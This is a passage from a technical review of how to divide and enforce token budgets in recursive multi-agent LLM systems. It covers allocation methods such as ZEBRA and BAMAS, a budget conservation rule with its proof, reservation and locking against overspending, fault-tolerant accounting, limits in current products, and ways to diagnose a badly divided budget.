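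Part of the problem with the direct split was that it left 30.2% of the budget unused, because the step-planning phase could spend only 40% of its share and the coding phase only 55%. The sum version of ZEBRA still left 20.1% unused. Re-dividing the budget partway through did not raise the mean score. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen had the controller estimate new curves after the second phase and split what remained. The mean score was 0.501, or 0.525 if a model first rated the work done so far, compared with 0.526 for the sum version without reallocation. Only two phases were left by then, so there was little to re-divide, whereas a parent with a dozen running children has more room to improve its split.

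### How wrong the curves can be

ZEBRA can work with imprecise estimates as long as they distinguish a task's phases from one another. Giving each task the curves from another task lowered the score from 0.543 to 0.527 on a subset of 60 problems. Swapping the curves among a task's own phases lowered it to 0.517. Independent random errors of about 50% had little effect on the score. Errors of the same size that tended to go in one direction lowered the score on the subset from 0.538 to 0.488, no better than the direct split's 0.510.

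Estimates are likely to be too low, since all eight models that Bai and colleagues tested underestimated their own token use. If a controller underestimates every subtask's needs by the same factor, the solver divides the budget as if it were that many times larger. In the example with a budget of 2, a twofold underestimate lowers the total from 0.64 to 0.61, which still beats the 0.58 of equal shares. A fivefold underestimate lowers it to 0.55. The solver then gives nearly half the budget to the third subtask, which should have received none. A parent with a log can correct for its usual error before dividing the budget.

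Two features of the tests limit how far the results carry over. The main scores count the best program from each run, chosen using hidden tests that a real agent wouldn't have. Counting the last working program instead lowered every score but left a similar gap, 0.484 for the product version against 0.458 for the direct split. The main runs also used mid-2024 versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, which are far behind current models. With the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro as controller, ZEBRA scored 0.529 and 0.536 on the 60-problem subset, against 0.508 for the direct split, so the solver still helped when the controller was a better model. But the phases still ran on the old models, and a current agent's curves may look quite different.

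### Choosing the models and the structure too

ZEBRA takes the models and the order of work as given. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *BAMAS*, let the budget decide both. Their system first chooses its models by integer programming, a method of optimising over whole numbers, since a parent can't start half an agent. It estimates what one call to each model would cost and picks the most valuable set that fits the budget, with at least two agents. The value *W*ᵢ of a model of rank *i* is

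*W*ᵢ = 1 + Σ *W*ⱼ × ⌊*B*/*c*ⱼ⌋

where the sum runs over all weaker models and ⌊*B*/*c*ⱼ⌋ is the number of calls to model *j* that the budget could buy. If the budget could buy seven calls to the weaker of two models, the stronger one counts as eight. One strong model is therefore always worth more than any affordable group of weaker ones.

A second component, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses whether the agents work in sequence, in parallel, in a loop with a critic, or under a planner. The training rewards success, adds a bonus for money left over after a success, and penalises going over budget.

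On a set of short Python tasks, BAMAS solved 82.6% at an average cost of $0.00053. MetaGPT, an established multi-agent framework, solved 82.2% at $0.0037, and the paper's headline saving of 86% comes from this comparison. Much of that saving is due to the choice of baseline, since two agents working in sequence, both on DeepSeek-V3, solved 80.8% for $0.00104. On school maths, the same pair scored 95.1% for $0.00062 and BAMAS scored 95.3% for $0.00054. Yang and colleagues didn't test a single agent, which would probably have been competitive on problems this short.

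BAMAS rarely went over its budget. In the worst case, on harder maths, it did so on 30 of 1,000 tasks. But its cost estimates assume the longest answers seen in a sample, so most runs finish far below the limit. On school maths, raising the limit from $0.0016 to $0.002 left its average spending unchanged at $0.00054.

The trained component never chose the planner in any test, at any budget. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the planner's cost and the risk that a poor plan ruins the whole run. Of the four structures, a planner with workers is the closest to a parent with children, but maths problems and short programs give a planner little to do, so the result is weak evidence about research or large coding projects. *MeterRouter* (2026) makes similar choices one agent at a time, picking each agent's role and model while taking into account how much money is left.

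### When a child divides its share again

If a child delegates, its curve *V* gives the best total quality that its own children can reach with each amount of budget, like the branch curves that Zilberstein and Russell calculated from the leaves upwards. If every grandchild has diminishing returns and their results add up, *V* has diminishing returns too. Its slope equals the shadow price inside the child's own split. When the root equalises the slopes of its children's curves, it therefore equalises the prices inside all the branches, so one price holds throughout the tree.

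Suppose the second and third subtasks from the earlier example belong to one child. With a budget of 10, the root gives 1.94 to the first subtask and 8.06 to that child, which splits it into 3.44 and 4.61. The shares and the total of 1.63 are the same as before, apart from rounding. If the root instead gave its two children 5 each, the delegating child's best split would be 2.57 and 2.43. The total would fall to 1.42, lower than the 1.57 from equal shares among all three leaves, because the child can't make up for the root's poor split. Comparing marginal values would reveal the mistake, since another unit of budget would add 0.003 in one branch and 0.11 in the other.

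To use this rule, the root needs *V* from each child before it sets any budgets. A child could report the quality it expects at a few budget sizes, but it would first have to plan its own delegation, and its children might have to do the same. ZEBRA's controller had overhead equal to a third of the budget even with only one level to divide. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen leave recursive allocation to future work, and neither they nor Yang and colleagues tested it.

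Recursion can also create curves that the marginal rule can't handle. Every new grandchild uses tokens to start up before it returns anything, so *V* can rise in steps. A child's returns can also grow at first if it needs several subtasks to succeed, even when each subtask has diminishing returns. Suppose a child needs to complete both subtasks from the six-attempt example. Its first attempt adds nothing to its chance of success, because one attempt can't finish two subtasks. The second adds 2.5 percentage points and the fifth adds 3.4.

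### Where the marginal rule fails

Suppose two subtasks each return 1 if they get at least 6 units and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 10. Giving each 5 satisfies the rule of equal marginal returns, but the total return is 0. Giving 6 or more to one subtask and dropping the other returns 1.

For curves with a threshold, the parent needs a second test. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, fund a question only if its expected value exceeds λ times its whole allocation, including the tokens spent before the threshold. Questions that fail this test get nothing. The researchers trained a small model to predict each question's threshold from the length of its solution, then divided a shared budget over 500 maths questions of mixed difficulty. The table gives the percentage answered correctly:

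| Average tokens per question | Equal shares | Shares by predicted length | Threshold rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 3.0% | 0.6% | 14.6% |
| 512 | 12.4% | 4.6% | 16.4% |
| 1,024 | 17.4% | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| 2,048 | 21.6% | 22.8% | 22.8% |

Dividing the budget in proportion to predicted length did worst at the tightest budgets. It gave every question the same fraction of what it needed, so almost none had enough to finish. Dividing it in proportion to past compute use works the same way. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen found that this method did well with half the usual compute, but its performance could collapse with a tenth.

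Most of the gain came from dropping questions, since a simpler rule that allocated compute to the shortest questions first and dropped the rest scored 14.2% at the tightest budget. Dropping is easier when the questions are unrelated. If the root drops Singapore, its report has a gap. When the user needs all three cities, the root may do better to ask all three children for less detail.

The rule also assumes that each subtask's curve stays the same when another subtask's budget changes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *AgentTTS* that this assumption fails in a two-step task, where one model retrieves documents and another uses them to answer a question. The answering model generated several answers and merged them. With good retrieval, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did best with 10 answers. With middling retrieval it needed 20, and with poor retrieval it was still improving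 at 90. Past the best number, more answers often made the result worse because the model had trouble merging them. Using more compute on retrieval therefore reduces the amount worth using on the answer, and a parent agent that estimates the two curves separately will miss this effect.

AgentTTS divides the budget by trial and error. A language model proposes a choice of models and a split of the budget, runs them on 50 sample tasks, reads the scores and tries again, up to 50 times. On one set of questions it found its best configuration in 2.5 hours, while the next fastest method took 8.3 hours. On another kind of task the search took 64 hours. Such a search can be worthwhile for a workflow that will run thousands of times, but not for a single research question. The parent also can't easily work out afterwards which subtask deserved the credit. Wu and Deng note that a token's value may lie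 in a later step that it makes possible, and that measuring this exactly would require repeating the run many times with parts removed.

Subtasks that don't exist yet are the hardest to budget for. In the system that Gandhi and colleagues trained, each agent decides during its run how many children to start and what to ask them, so no one can draw the children's curves beforehand. The 1975 permits weren't on the root's list of subtasks, so the best split of the budget across that list would have given them nothing. The root can allow for unforeseen subtasks only by holding some budget back or by dividing it in stages as subtasks become known.

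## How to keep the whole tree within its budget

Even if the root chooses good shares for London, Stockholm and Singapore, the tree can still exceed its budget, because the Singapore child starts children that the root never sees. To limit the total, every agent has to follow the same rule when it passes budget on, and the software that runs the agents has to enforce that rule.

### The conservation rule

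What a parent uses itself plus what it grants to its children may not exceed its own budget. For an agent A,

*c*_A + Σ *B*_child ≤ *B*_A

where *B*_A is A's budget, *c*_A is everything A uses on its own turns, including synthesis, and the sum runs over all the children it starts. The congestion-charge run follows this rule, since the root's reserve and its three grants, at 150,000 tokens each, add up to its 600,000.

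Talluri, Anne and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation*, prove by induction that this local rule bounds the whole tree. The claim is that an agent and all its descendants together use at most that agent's budget. A leaf has no descendants, so the claim holds if the leaf keeps to its own budget. Now take a parent whose children all satisfy the claim. Its branch uses

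*c*_A + Σ (use of each child's branch) ≤ *c*_A + Σ *B*_child ≤ *B*_A

so the parent satisfies the claim too. Repeating this step level by level extends the claim to the root, whose branch is the whole tree.

The term *c*_A is easy to forget. Without it, the children's budgets would only have to add up to the parent's, so a parent could use its entire budget and then grant the same amount to its children. Every level could do the same, so a tree of depth 2 could use three times its budget. In the paper's worked example, three children together receive all 30 of the root's turns and all 100 of its tool calls, so the root can't take a turn of its own without breaking the rule.

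The proof also needs some assumptions:

- No agent exceeds its own budget, and every cost passes through the software that tracks it.
- Each tool call has a fixed cost.
- Every agent stops after a finite number of steps and has finitely many actions to choose from at each step.

The fixed-cost assumption fails for language models because their answers vary in length. Talluri and colleagues show that the rule then limits only the expected total, and they add a formula that limits the chance of going over budget. With their limits of 50 turns and 6,000 tokens per turn, the chance that an agent uses twice its budget of 100,000 tokens is at most one in 67,000. But the same formula only limits the chance of a 10% overrun to 89%, which is almost no guarantee.

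### Checking a plan before the first call

Talluri and colleagues use the rule to reject bad plans before any model runs. Each agent's budget has six limits: turns, tool calls, tokens, seconds, retries and handoffs. A program visits every agent in the plan once and checks the rule separately for each limit, so an agent can't make up for too many tool calls by using fewer tokens.

Adding up the children's budgets works badly for time, because children can run in parallel. Three parallel children with 120 seconds each finish within 120 seconds, but their limits add up to 360, so the check would reject them under a parent with 300 seconds. A parent with a deadline should instead compare that deadline with the time taken by the slowest chain of agents.

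The check at the start also needs a complete plan, but the Singapore child decides to delegate only after it has started work. A recursive system therefore needs the check at every grant as well as at the start. Because the rule is local, the software can check the child's two new grants against the child's 150,000 tokens without looking at the rest of the tree.

There is little evidence yet on how the system performs in practice. Talluri and colleagues tested it on five multi-step jobs in a stand-in for real coding environments. It completed all five, but they left full benchmark runs for later. Their published algorithm can also let an agent exceed a limit, because it checks before each turn only whether the agent has already reached that limit. For example, an agent with 1,000 tokens left could still start a call that uses 20,000.

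### The life of a grant

Closing that gap means setting the money aside before each call. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, describes a procedure that amounts to five steps:

1. Estimate the most that the next call could cost, from the length of its input and the limit on its output.
2. Reserve that amount by subtracting it from the balance, or refuse the call if the balance is too small.
3. Make the call.
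4. Record what the provider reports that the call used.
5. Refund the difference.

Suppose the child researching the 1975 permits has 60,000 tokens, a context of 20,500 and an output limit of 4,000. Before calling the model, it reserves 24,500, which leaves 35,500. The model writes 800 tokens, so the call uses 21,300, and the refund of 3,200 brings the balance to 38,700. A parent can do the same for a whole child, reserving the grant when the child starts and taking back the remainder when it finishes.

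Khan compared this procedure with five existing setups, using an agent stuck in a retry loop with a 2-cent cap. Some setups limited the number of steps and others checked the cost after each call. All five went over the cap in all 30 runs, while the version that reserved first never did. A four-line Python counter using the same estimates did equally well in single-agent tests.

The bound holds only if the estimate is never too low, the provider enforces the output limit and reports usage truthfully, and prices don't change during the run. Khan excludes reasoning models because some providers bill for hidden reasoning that the output limit doesn't cover. This seems to be less of a problem on Claude models, since Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes the output limit, `max_tokens`, as a hard cap on all the tokens a request generates and advises leaving room in it for thinking.

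Safe estimates reserve more budget than calls use, which limits how many calls can run at once. Khan's default method, which estimates tokens from the length of the text in bytes, reserves four to six times what a call actually uses. A method that adapts to earlier calls reserves a median of 2.11 times actual use. Counting with the provider's tokenizer brings the ratio close to 1 but adds about one to two seconds per call. If a tree has a budget of 600,000 tokens and each call uses 25,000, exact reservations allow 24 calls at once, while fivefold reservations allow four.

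Reserving more than calls use also leaves the last part of a budget unspent. In one live test with a cap of 5 cents, Khan's program completed 22 of 40 tasks and refused the other 18 after spending 4.04 cents. The remaining 0.96 cents was slightly less than the program had to reserve for one more call.

### When several children read one balance

Reserving first isn't enough if several children share a balance and the software lets them check it at the same moment. Khan reproduced this fault with three children on Claude Haiku 4.5. They shared a balance of 60 units, where a unit is a thousandth of a cent. Each call was estimated at 31 units and actually cost 23. The first child checked that the balance covered its estimate and started its call. While it waited for the model, the other two checked the same balance of 60 and started theirs. All three calls were under way before any child recorded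 its cost, and together they cost 69 units, 9 more than the balance.

| Version | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared balance, no lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Shared balance with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Separate shares | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

A lock makes checking and reserving a single step that only one child can perform at a time. The first child reserves 31, which leaves 29, and the program refuses the other two. With separate shares of 20 each, no child can reserve the 31 it needs, so nothing runs even though 60 units would cover two calls. Queuing the other two children would have used the locked budget better, because the balance rises to 37 when the first child returns its unused units, which is enough for a second call.

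A fourth safe version, which used a lock in another programming language, also stayed within budget in all 30 runs, though on a shorter prompt. Each version's 30 runs were nearly identical, so they show how the fault works but not how often it occurs. Khan also varied the budget and found that the unguarded version overspent only when the three calls cost more than the cap. A team that tests with generous budgets can therefore miss the fault.

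Khan's remedy is to write the budget as a value that the compiler for the Rust programming language won't let anyone copy. Once a parent has split its budget, code that uses the original again doesn't compile. A correct lock would limit spending just as well, but a programmer can forget to add one. The compiler's check works only inside one program, so agents on several machines need a shared ledger.

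### Fixed shares and common pools

The parent also has to decide whether its children get separate shares or draw on one pool. With a pool, any child can use tokens the others don't need, but one child can also leave too few for its siblings. If the three city agents share 450,000 tokens and the Singapore agent keeps a 125,000-token paper in its context for three turns, it uses 375,000, leaving 75,000 for London and Stockholm. Fixed shares would have protected the other two agents' budgets, but Singapore couldn't have used the 130,000 tokens London left unused.

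Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, combine the two. The parent first sets aside a reserve, typically 10 to 15% of the budget, for coordination and surprises. It divides the rest in proportion to each subtask's estimated complexity, or equally if it has no estimates. It can also let the children request amounts, with a cap so that none can claim too much. When a child finishes, its unused budget goes into a pool with the reserve:

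available = reserve + Σ (share − amount used), summed over finished children

When the London child finishes after using 20,000 of its 150,000 tokens, it returns the other 130,000 to the root. The root's reserve grows from 150,000 to 280,000, less whatever the root has used. The conservation rule still holds because London's grant shrinks to 20,000 at the same time. If the root then gives some of this budget to the permit researcher, it has to raise the Singapore agent's budget by the same amount, or the rule fails one level down. A child returns nothing while it is still running, so a slow child with a large share can hold back budget that its siblings need.

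Ye and Tan tested the system on 50 research topics, each handled by a researcher, an analyst and a report writer sharing 100,000 tokens. They report no violations of the conservation rule, meaning that the agents' shares never added up to more than the total. But an agent could still exceed its own share, and in one run an agent allotted 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software stopped it. This can happen because the software checks usage after each action, and a call's token count is known only when the call ends. Reserving the maximum a call could use before it starts, as Khan does, would prevent this.

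In another test, a coding agent and a reviewer worked on 70 programming problems. With a cap of 50,000 tokens and three rounds, they used an average of 3,461 tokens, compared with 34,606 when they had six rounds and no cap. The standard deviation fell from about 73,000 tokens to about 3,200. The capped pair solved 52.9% of the problems and the uncapped pair 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Average use was so far below the cap that the limit on rounds, or the budget messages in the prompts, probably reduced token use more than the cap did.

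### Crashes, retries and late replies

A parent can safely reclaim a child's budget only if the child has not spent it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes how this can go wrong when a parent has a budget of two paid calls and grants one to each of two children, A and B. B makes its call. A sends its request, but the reply gets lost, so the parent assumes that A has failed and gives A's call to B. B uses that call too, and then A's original request goes through. The children have made three calls on a budget of two, although the grants never added up to more than two.

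A longer timeout doesn't solve the problem. From the parent's side, a request that never arrived looks the same as one whose reply is late. Zhu and Wang therefore put every unit of budget in exactly one of six states:

| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Available | An agent may spend or grant it |
| In transit | It is on its way from one agent to another |
| Reserved | An agent has set it aside for a request it hasn't sent |
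| Quarantined | The request may have gone out, and its outcome is unknown |
| Committed | The request succeeded and used it |
| Forfeited | Nobody could establish the outcome, so nobody may use it again |

The six amounts always add up to the original budget. Before the system sends a request, it moves a unit into quarantine and saves that change to disk, so the unit is still in quarantine if the agent crashes and restarts. The unit becomes available again only if the gateway, the program that passes requests to the outside service, proves that it never accepted the request and never will. If a receipt is for less than the reserved amount, the system releases the difference. A retry carries the same identifier as the original request, so the gateway returns the stored result instead of making and charging for a second call.

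Agents that pool tokens for shared work must also avoid counting the same tokens twice. Suppose the London and Stockholm agents each contribute 20,000 tokens to one analysis of how traffic would have changed without a charge. The agent that writes it then has 40,000. If both contributions were really the same 20,000 tokens, recorded twice after a retry, that agent could spend 20,000 tokens more than it was given. Zhu and Wang let an agent merge grants only if they come from separate parts of the original budget.

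They also prove that if two agents lose contact while one unit remains in a common pool, and each is allowed to spend it without asking the other, both could spend it and exceed the budget. To prevent this, the system has to assign the unit to one agent beforehand or make at least one of them wait. Agents on unreliable connections need fixed shares, because a common pool works only while they can reach its ledger.

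Zhu and Wang ran ten test cases on local databases and killed processes nine times at awkward moments. None of the ten overspent, and their checker caught a deliberately faulty version that refunded after a timeout. They also checked every reachable state of a model with two units and two agents. They didn't test the system with a real model provider. Its guarantee depends on a gateway that can report the outcome of each request and enforce a maximum charge.

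If the provider can't confirm what happened to a lost call, the safe choice is to count its full reservation as used. With two lost replies, the permit researcher would lose 49,000 of its 60,000 tokens without getting any output from them.

### What current products limit

Coding agents mostly limit the shape of the tree. OpenAI's *Subagents* lists settings for Codex, its coding agent, that cap how many agent threads can be open at once and how many levels deep they can nest. Its example allows six threads and a depth of one, which rules out grandchildren. *Codex CLI MultiAgentV2* (Vaughan, 2026) also lists a limit of 1,800 seconds per worker for certain batch jobs. These settings don't cap the tree's total compute, because the root can start another child whenever one closes. Claude Code's default limits don't cap the total either.

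A depth limit alone can still allow an enormous tree. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer et al., 2026) describes agents that write a program to start their subagents. The default depth limit is three, but there is no fixed limit on the number of subagents. One example uses a subagent for each of the 1,772 entries in a document. If each subagent needed 3,790 tokens of orientation, as in Anthropic's illustrative session, starting them all would take 6.7 million tokens. With GPT-5, the system scored 81.4% on OOLONG's synthetic questions, compared with 71.8% for an ordinary coding agent. Lumer and colleagues didn't measure token use, so extra compute may account for some of the gain.

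Other controls act on one agent at a time. Anthropic lets developers show some Claude models a countdown of the tokens left for a task. The model uses it to pace itself but may exceed the limit. The countdown counts each piece of text once, however often the model rereads it, so the 20-turn agent from the first section would use 40,000 tokens of its countdown while processing 420,000. It also covers only the text that agent sees, so a child's report would count against its parent's countdown, but the pages the child read to write it would not.

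Effort settings change how much a model reasons but don't cap it. OpenAI warns that higher effort uses more tokens. A child inherits its parent's effort unless someone configures it otherwise, so raising the root's effort can increase token use by every agent below it. At OpenAI's Ultra level, the model can also decide to delegate without being asked.

A spending cap can cover the whole tree. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a dollar cap for sessions that run on Anthropic's servers. The cap applies to the combined token costs of all threads, including those of subagents. The software checks the total between requests, so the request that exceeds the cap still finishes. In Avilla's example, a session with a $0.10 cap stopped at $0.12. The overshoot would be larger with many subagents running, since each could probably finish one more request. A session that reaches its cap pauses with its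 work intact and continues if someone raises the cap. Search fees would be extra because the cap counts only token costs.

Docker's *Budget* describes a similar cap on money, tokens or time for a whole run, along with named budgets that individual agents can join. Anthropic's *Set a spend limit* describes a monthly limit on an organisation's spending on Claude in its Slack channels, which is too broad to control one run.

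| Control | What it covers | Does it bound the tree's cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Thread and depth limits | Agents open at once, levels of nesting | No |
| `max_tokens` | The output of one request | No |
| Token countdown | One agent's work on a task | No, and the model may exceed it |
| Effort | How much an agent reasons | No |
| Named budget | The agents that join it | Only if every agent joins |
| Session or run-wide budget | Every agent in the run | Yes, apart from requests already under way |

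All children share a session or run-wide cap, so one child can still use it up and stop all the others. A developer can protect the others by giving each child its own grant under the conservation rule and keeping the run-wide cap to limit compute that the grants don't count.

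## How to tell that a budget was badly divided

A run can stay within its budget and still waste much of it. If the congestion-charge report comes back without the 1975 permit figures, the budget may have been badly divided. But 600,000 tokens may also have been too few for three cities, or the model may have been unable to find the figures with any budget. The report has the same gap in all three cases, but each needs a different remedy.

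### What counts as a bad division

A budget was badly divided if another split of the same total would give a better final answer on average. Let *Q*(*x*) be the expected quality of the final answer under split *x*, counting the parent's reserve as one of the shares. The loss from split *x* is *Q* at the best split minus *Q*(*x*). In the earlier example with three subtasks and a budget of 10, equal shares gave 1.57 and the best split gave 1.63, so the loss was 0.06.

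| Cause of the failure | Moving budget between subtasks | Adding to the total |
|---|---|---|
| Bad split | Helps | May help, but costs more |
| Total too small | Doesn't help | Helps |
| Model can't do the task | Doesn't help | Doesn't help |

The budget in the congestion-charge run was badly divided, because the permit researcher could have read the long paper it needed if it had been given 100,000 of the London researcher's unused tokens. If the London and Stockholm researchers had also run out of tokens, the total budget would have been too small. If the paper had been a scan that the model couldn't read, no budget would have helped.

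The definition refers to averages because a sensible split, like the root's equal one, can still turn out badly in a single run. A team should change its splitting rule only if another rule does better over many runs.

### Signs in the logs

The clearest sign is that one subtask ran out of budget while another left part of its share unused. In the ZEBRA experiments, 30.2% of the budget went unused when a model set the shares itself. Neither observation is enough alone, because an unused share may only mean that the total budget was larger than needed, and a subtask that ran out may have been repeating work without making progress.

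A parent can check whether a child was repeating work without making progress by counting how often it returned to the same files. Bai and colleagues found that this was common in the runs that used the most tokens. On the 230 bugs that all eight models solved, about half the file actions of Qwen3-Coder, Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi-K2 were repeats. All the models tended to use more tokens on the 100 bugs that none of them solved, but the increase was under 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 and about 2 million for Kimi-K2. A child that keeps returning to the same files would probably use any extra budget to do more of the same. An agent has to look at a file again after changing it, so repeated views with no change in between are a better warning sign than the total number of repeats.

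A large share of the budget spent on messages between agents is harder to judge, because coordination always uses some tokens. *Brain-Inspired Graph Multi-Agent Systems for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that in three puzzle games, 46 to 56% of tokens went to the work itself and 17 to 25% to deciding which agent should act next. Most of the rest went to designing the group of agents. *Tokenomics* (2026) found that token use in ChatDev, a group of agents that writes software, was concentrated in the conversation during code review. Text that agents read but don't use is a clearer sign of a badly divided budget. *Phase-Scheduled Multi-Agent Systems for Token-Efficient Coordination* (2026) puts this at 29 to 38% of all tokens in code-review systems with five agents.

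Siblings can also duplicate each other's work. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes four agents that shared notes while improving a library for reading XML files. Within 13 minutes, two of them built the same two features, and neither duplicate raised the best score. One agent had posted a note claiming the second feature, but the other would have seen it only by rereading the notes. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), each subagent had five turns and no record of earlier searches, so it used its first turns on searches that overlapped with other subagents' searches. A parent can find overlap by comparing the queries its children ran and the pages they opened. It shouldn't count deliberate repetition, such as several independent attempts at one hard question.

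### Delegating too little or too much

The shape of the execution tree can also reveal a bad division. *ReDel* (Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch, 2024), an early toolkit for recursive agents, describes two errors found in its logs. An overcommitted agent tries to do too large a task by itself. It fills its context with search results, and in 2024 this sometimes pushed the original task out of the context window, so the agent summarised whatever was left. An undercommitted agent passes its whole task to a child, often because it wrongly expects the child to have tools that it lacks itself. The child may do the same, until the chain reaches the depth limit or runs out of time.

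If every agent in such a chain keeps 20% of its budget and passes on the rest, the fifth agent receives only 41% of the original budget, and no agent has started the task yet.

Zhu and colleagues counted a tree as overcommitted if it had at most two agents, and as undercommitted if it contained a chain of three or more agents with at most one child each. The questions in FanOutQA draw on many Wikipedia articles, and the tasks in WebArena are carried out on websites.

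| Model and error | FanOutQA | TravelPlanner | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, too little delegation | 22.7% | 41.1% | 31.3% |
| GPT-4o, too much | 11.3% | 0.5% | 44.8% |
| GPT-3.5, too little | 40.8% | 96.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-3.5, too much | 1.1% | 0% | 17.7% |

The stronger model delegated more, so it erred less often by delegating too little and more often by delegating too much. The counts for too little delegation are probably too high. The root had no tools for the task in these tests, so it needed at least one child even for a simple task. If that one child handled the task well, the run would still count as delegating too little.

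Taking away the root agent's tools, so that it had to delegate, raised GPT-4o's score on FanOutQA from 0.429 to 0.494, according to ReDel's *EMNLP Demo Experiments*. Without delegation, GPT-4o scored 0.394. The runs didn't have equal budgets, so the gain may partly come from more compute.

### Whether the run found an answer and whether it chose it

*Thinking Before Thinking*, a 2026 Meta study by Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, uses an artifact graph to add information about whether the work was any good, which tree shape doesn't show. Each node is a piece of work that an agent stored, such as an attempted proof or a critique. An arrow from one node to another means that the agent that produced the second piece received the first as context. If one worker criticises a proof and another repairs it, the repair has arrows from both the proof and the critique.

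They used the graph to compare two controllers that direct the same workers. One deliberates in several stages before each decision, and the other chooses each action in a single call.

Budget utilisation is the number of model calls the controller and workers made, divided by the number allowed. On ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding programs from their documentation and behaviour, the single-call controller with GPT-5.5 used about 18% of its 1,200 calls. The staged controller used 89 to 101%, depending on the model, and could pass 100% because workers already running were allowed to finish. Low utilisation isn't a fault if the answer is already right, but the single-call controller's score left room for improvement.

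The arrows in the graph show how much later work built on earlier work. On olympiad proofs with Gemini 3.1 Pro, the staged controller produced about twice as many pieces of work as the single-call controller, but roughly ten times as many arrows. Few arrows can mean that a parent is spending compute on new attempts when it could repair a promising one. The graph misses some connections, though, because a coding agent can read files that don't appear in it.

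The most useful measures for dividing a budget are coverage, here counted over everything a run produces, and selection, the chance that a run submits a correct answer if it has one. A run can submit only what it has produced, so

chance of success = coverage × selection

Suppose 60 of 100 runs produce a correct answer and 45 submit one. Coverage is 60%, selection is 75% (45 of 60) and success is 45%. In 40 of the 55 failures, no correct answer appeared, which suggests a problem with the children's budgets, their instructions or the model. In the other 15, the parent had a correct answer but chose a wrong one, so it may need a larger reserve for checking. Even perfect checking couldn't raise success above 60%, and taking tokens from the children to pay for it would lower that limit.

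With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the staged controller raised coverage by 20 percentage points on the olympiad proofs and by 10 on a set of long reasoning problems. The workers' own confidence barely helped with selection, ranking a correct proof above an incorrect one 55% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The controller's verdicts did so 88% of the time, so a parent agent using this model should run a separate check instead of relying on its children's confidence. With GPT-5.5 on the long reasoning problems, the difference nearly vanished.

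Better verdicts didn't always lead to a better choice of what to submit. Dahal and colleagues compared each submission with one picked at random from the finished candidates at the ends of the longest chains of work. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, the staged controller with GPT-5.5 beat the random pick by 11 points, and the single-call controller beat it by 3. On the long reasoning problems with Gemini, the single-call controller did slightly better than the staged one. All these measures of correctness require grading the intermediate answers, which the researchers couldn't do on ProgramBench.

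### Moving budget and rerunning

An event that appears in the logs of a failed run may not have caused the failure. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) gives an example from a safety test in which 84.6% of the tasks delivered their attack through responses from outside services. Those responses carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, almost the same share, so that figure doesn't show that agents are too trusting of them. Similarly, if a child ran out of budget in most failed runs, a team should check how often that happened in successful ones.

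The direct test is to move a fixed amount from one subtask to another, rerun the task and compare the final answers. For a small amount δ moved from subtask *i* to subtask *j*, the expected change in quality is about

δ × (*f*ⱼ′ − *f*ᵢ′)

where *f*′ is the marginal return. The test therefore measures the gap that the best split would close, and nobody has to estimate the curves.

Whether moving compute between subtasks improves the result depends on how much is moved. With equal shares in the three-subtask example, moving one unit from the first subtask to the third raises total quality by 0.05. Moving three units lowers it by 0.13, because the first subtask then has almost nothing. Moving too little can also fail, since a child that needs another 65,000 tokens to read a paper gains nothing from 10,000. If one transfer fails, a different one may still improve the result.

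Both splits should start from the same point, ideally just before the root hands out its grants, so that only the grants differ. That point can be hard to restore exactly. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored identical snapshots of a simulated environment with occasional tool failures, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of 24 cases at one failure rate and in 20 of 24 at a higher one. The snapshots had left out the position in the random number sequence, and saving it removed every difference. A team can guard against this problem by running both splits from the restored point, instead of comparing the new split with the old log.

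The team should also decide in advance which resources to hold equal when it compares two splits. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) lists six, including total tokens, money and elapsed time, and accepts a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of the chosen resources. This choice matters for stranded budget. If London's unused tokens go to the permits, the total granted stays the same but the total used rises. The new split is better under a fixed limit, which is what the definition requires, but it isn't more efficient per token.

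### Leaving out a subagent

Another test is to remove one subagent, rerun the task and treat the drop in quality as that subagent's contribution. This leave-one-out test can find a subagent that adds nothing, but its results are easy to misread.

Removing a child measures how much its whole share contributed, but a budget depends on how much the next token would add. Without the London child, the report would lose a city, so that child's contribution is large even though it didn't need 130,000 of its tokens. Removing a child also frees its budget. To learn whether the split was bad, the parent has to give that budget to the other children so that both runs have the same total.

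Overlap between agents causes a worse error. Suppose the London and Stockholm agents both find an analysis that adds 0.6 to the quality of the report. Each agent's measured contribution is zero, because removing one leaves the other to supply the analysis. A parent that cut both would lose the full 0.6.

The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by averaging an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined. Whichever of the two joins first adds 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.3. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves that the Shapley value always divides credit equally among identical contributions. But the parent can't tell from a score of 0.3 that it can safely drop one agent but not both. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) notes more generally that when agents interact, no single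 number per agent can describe what every group of them is worth.

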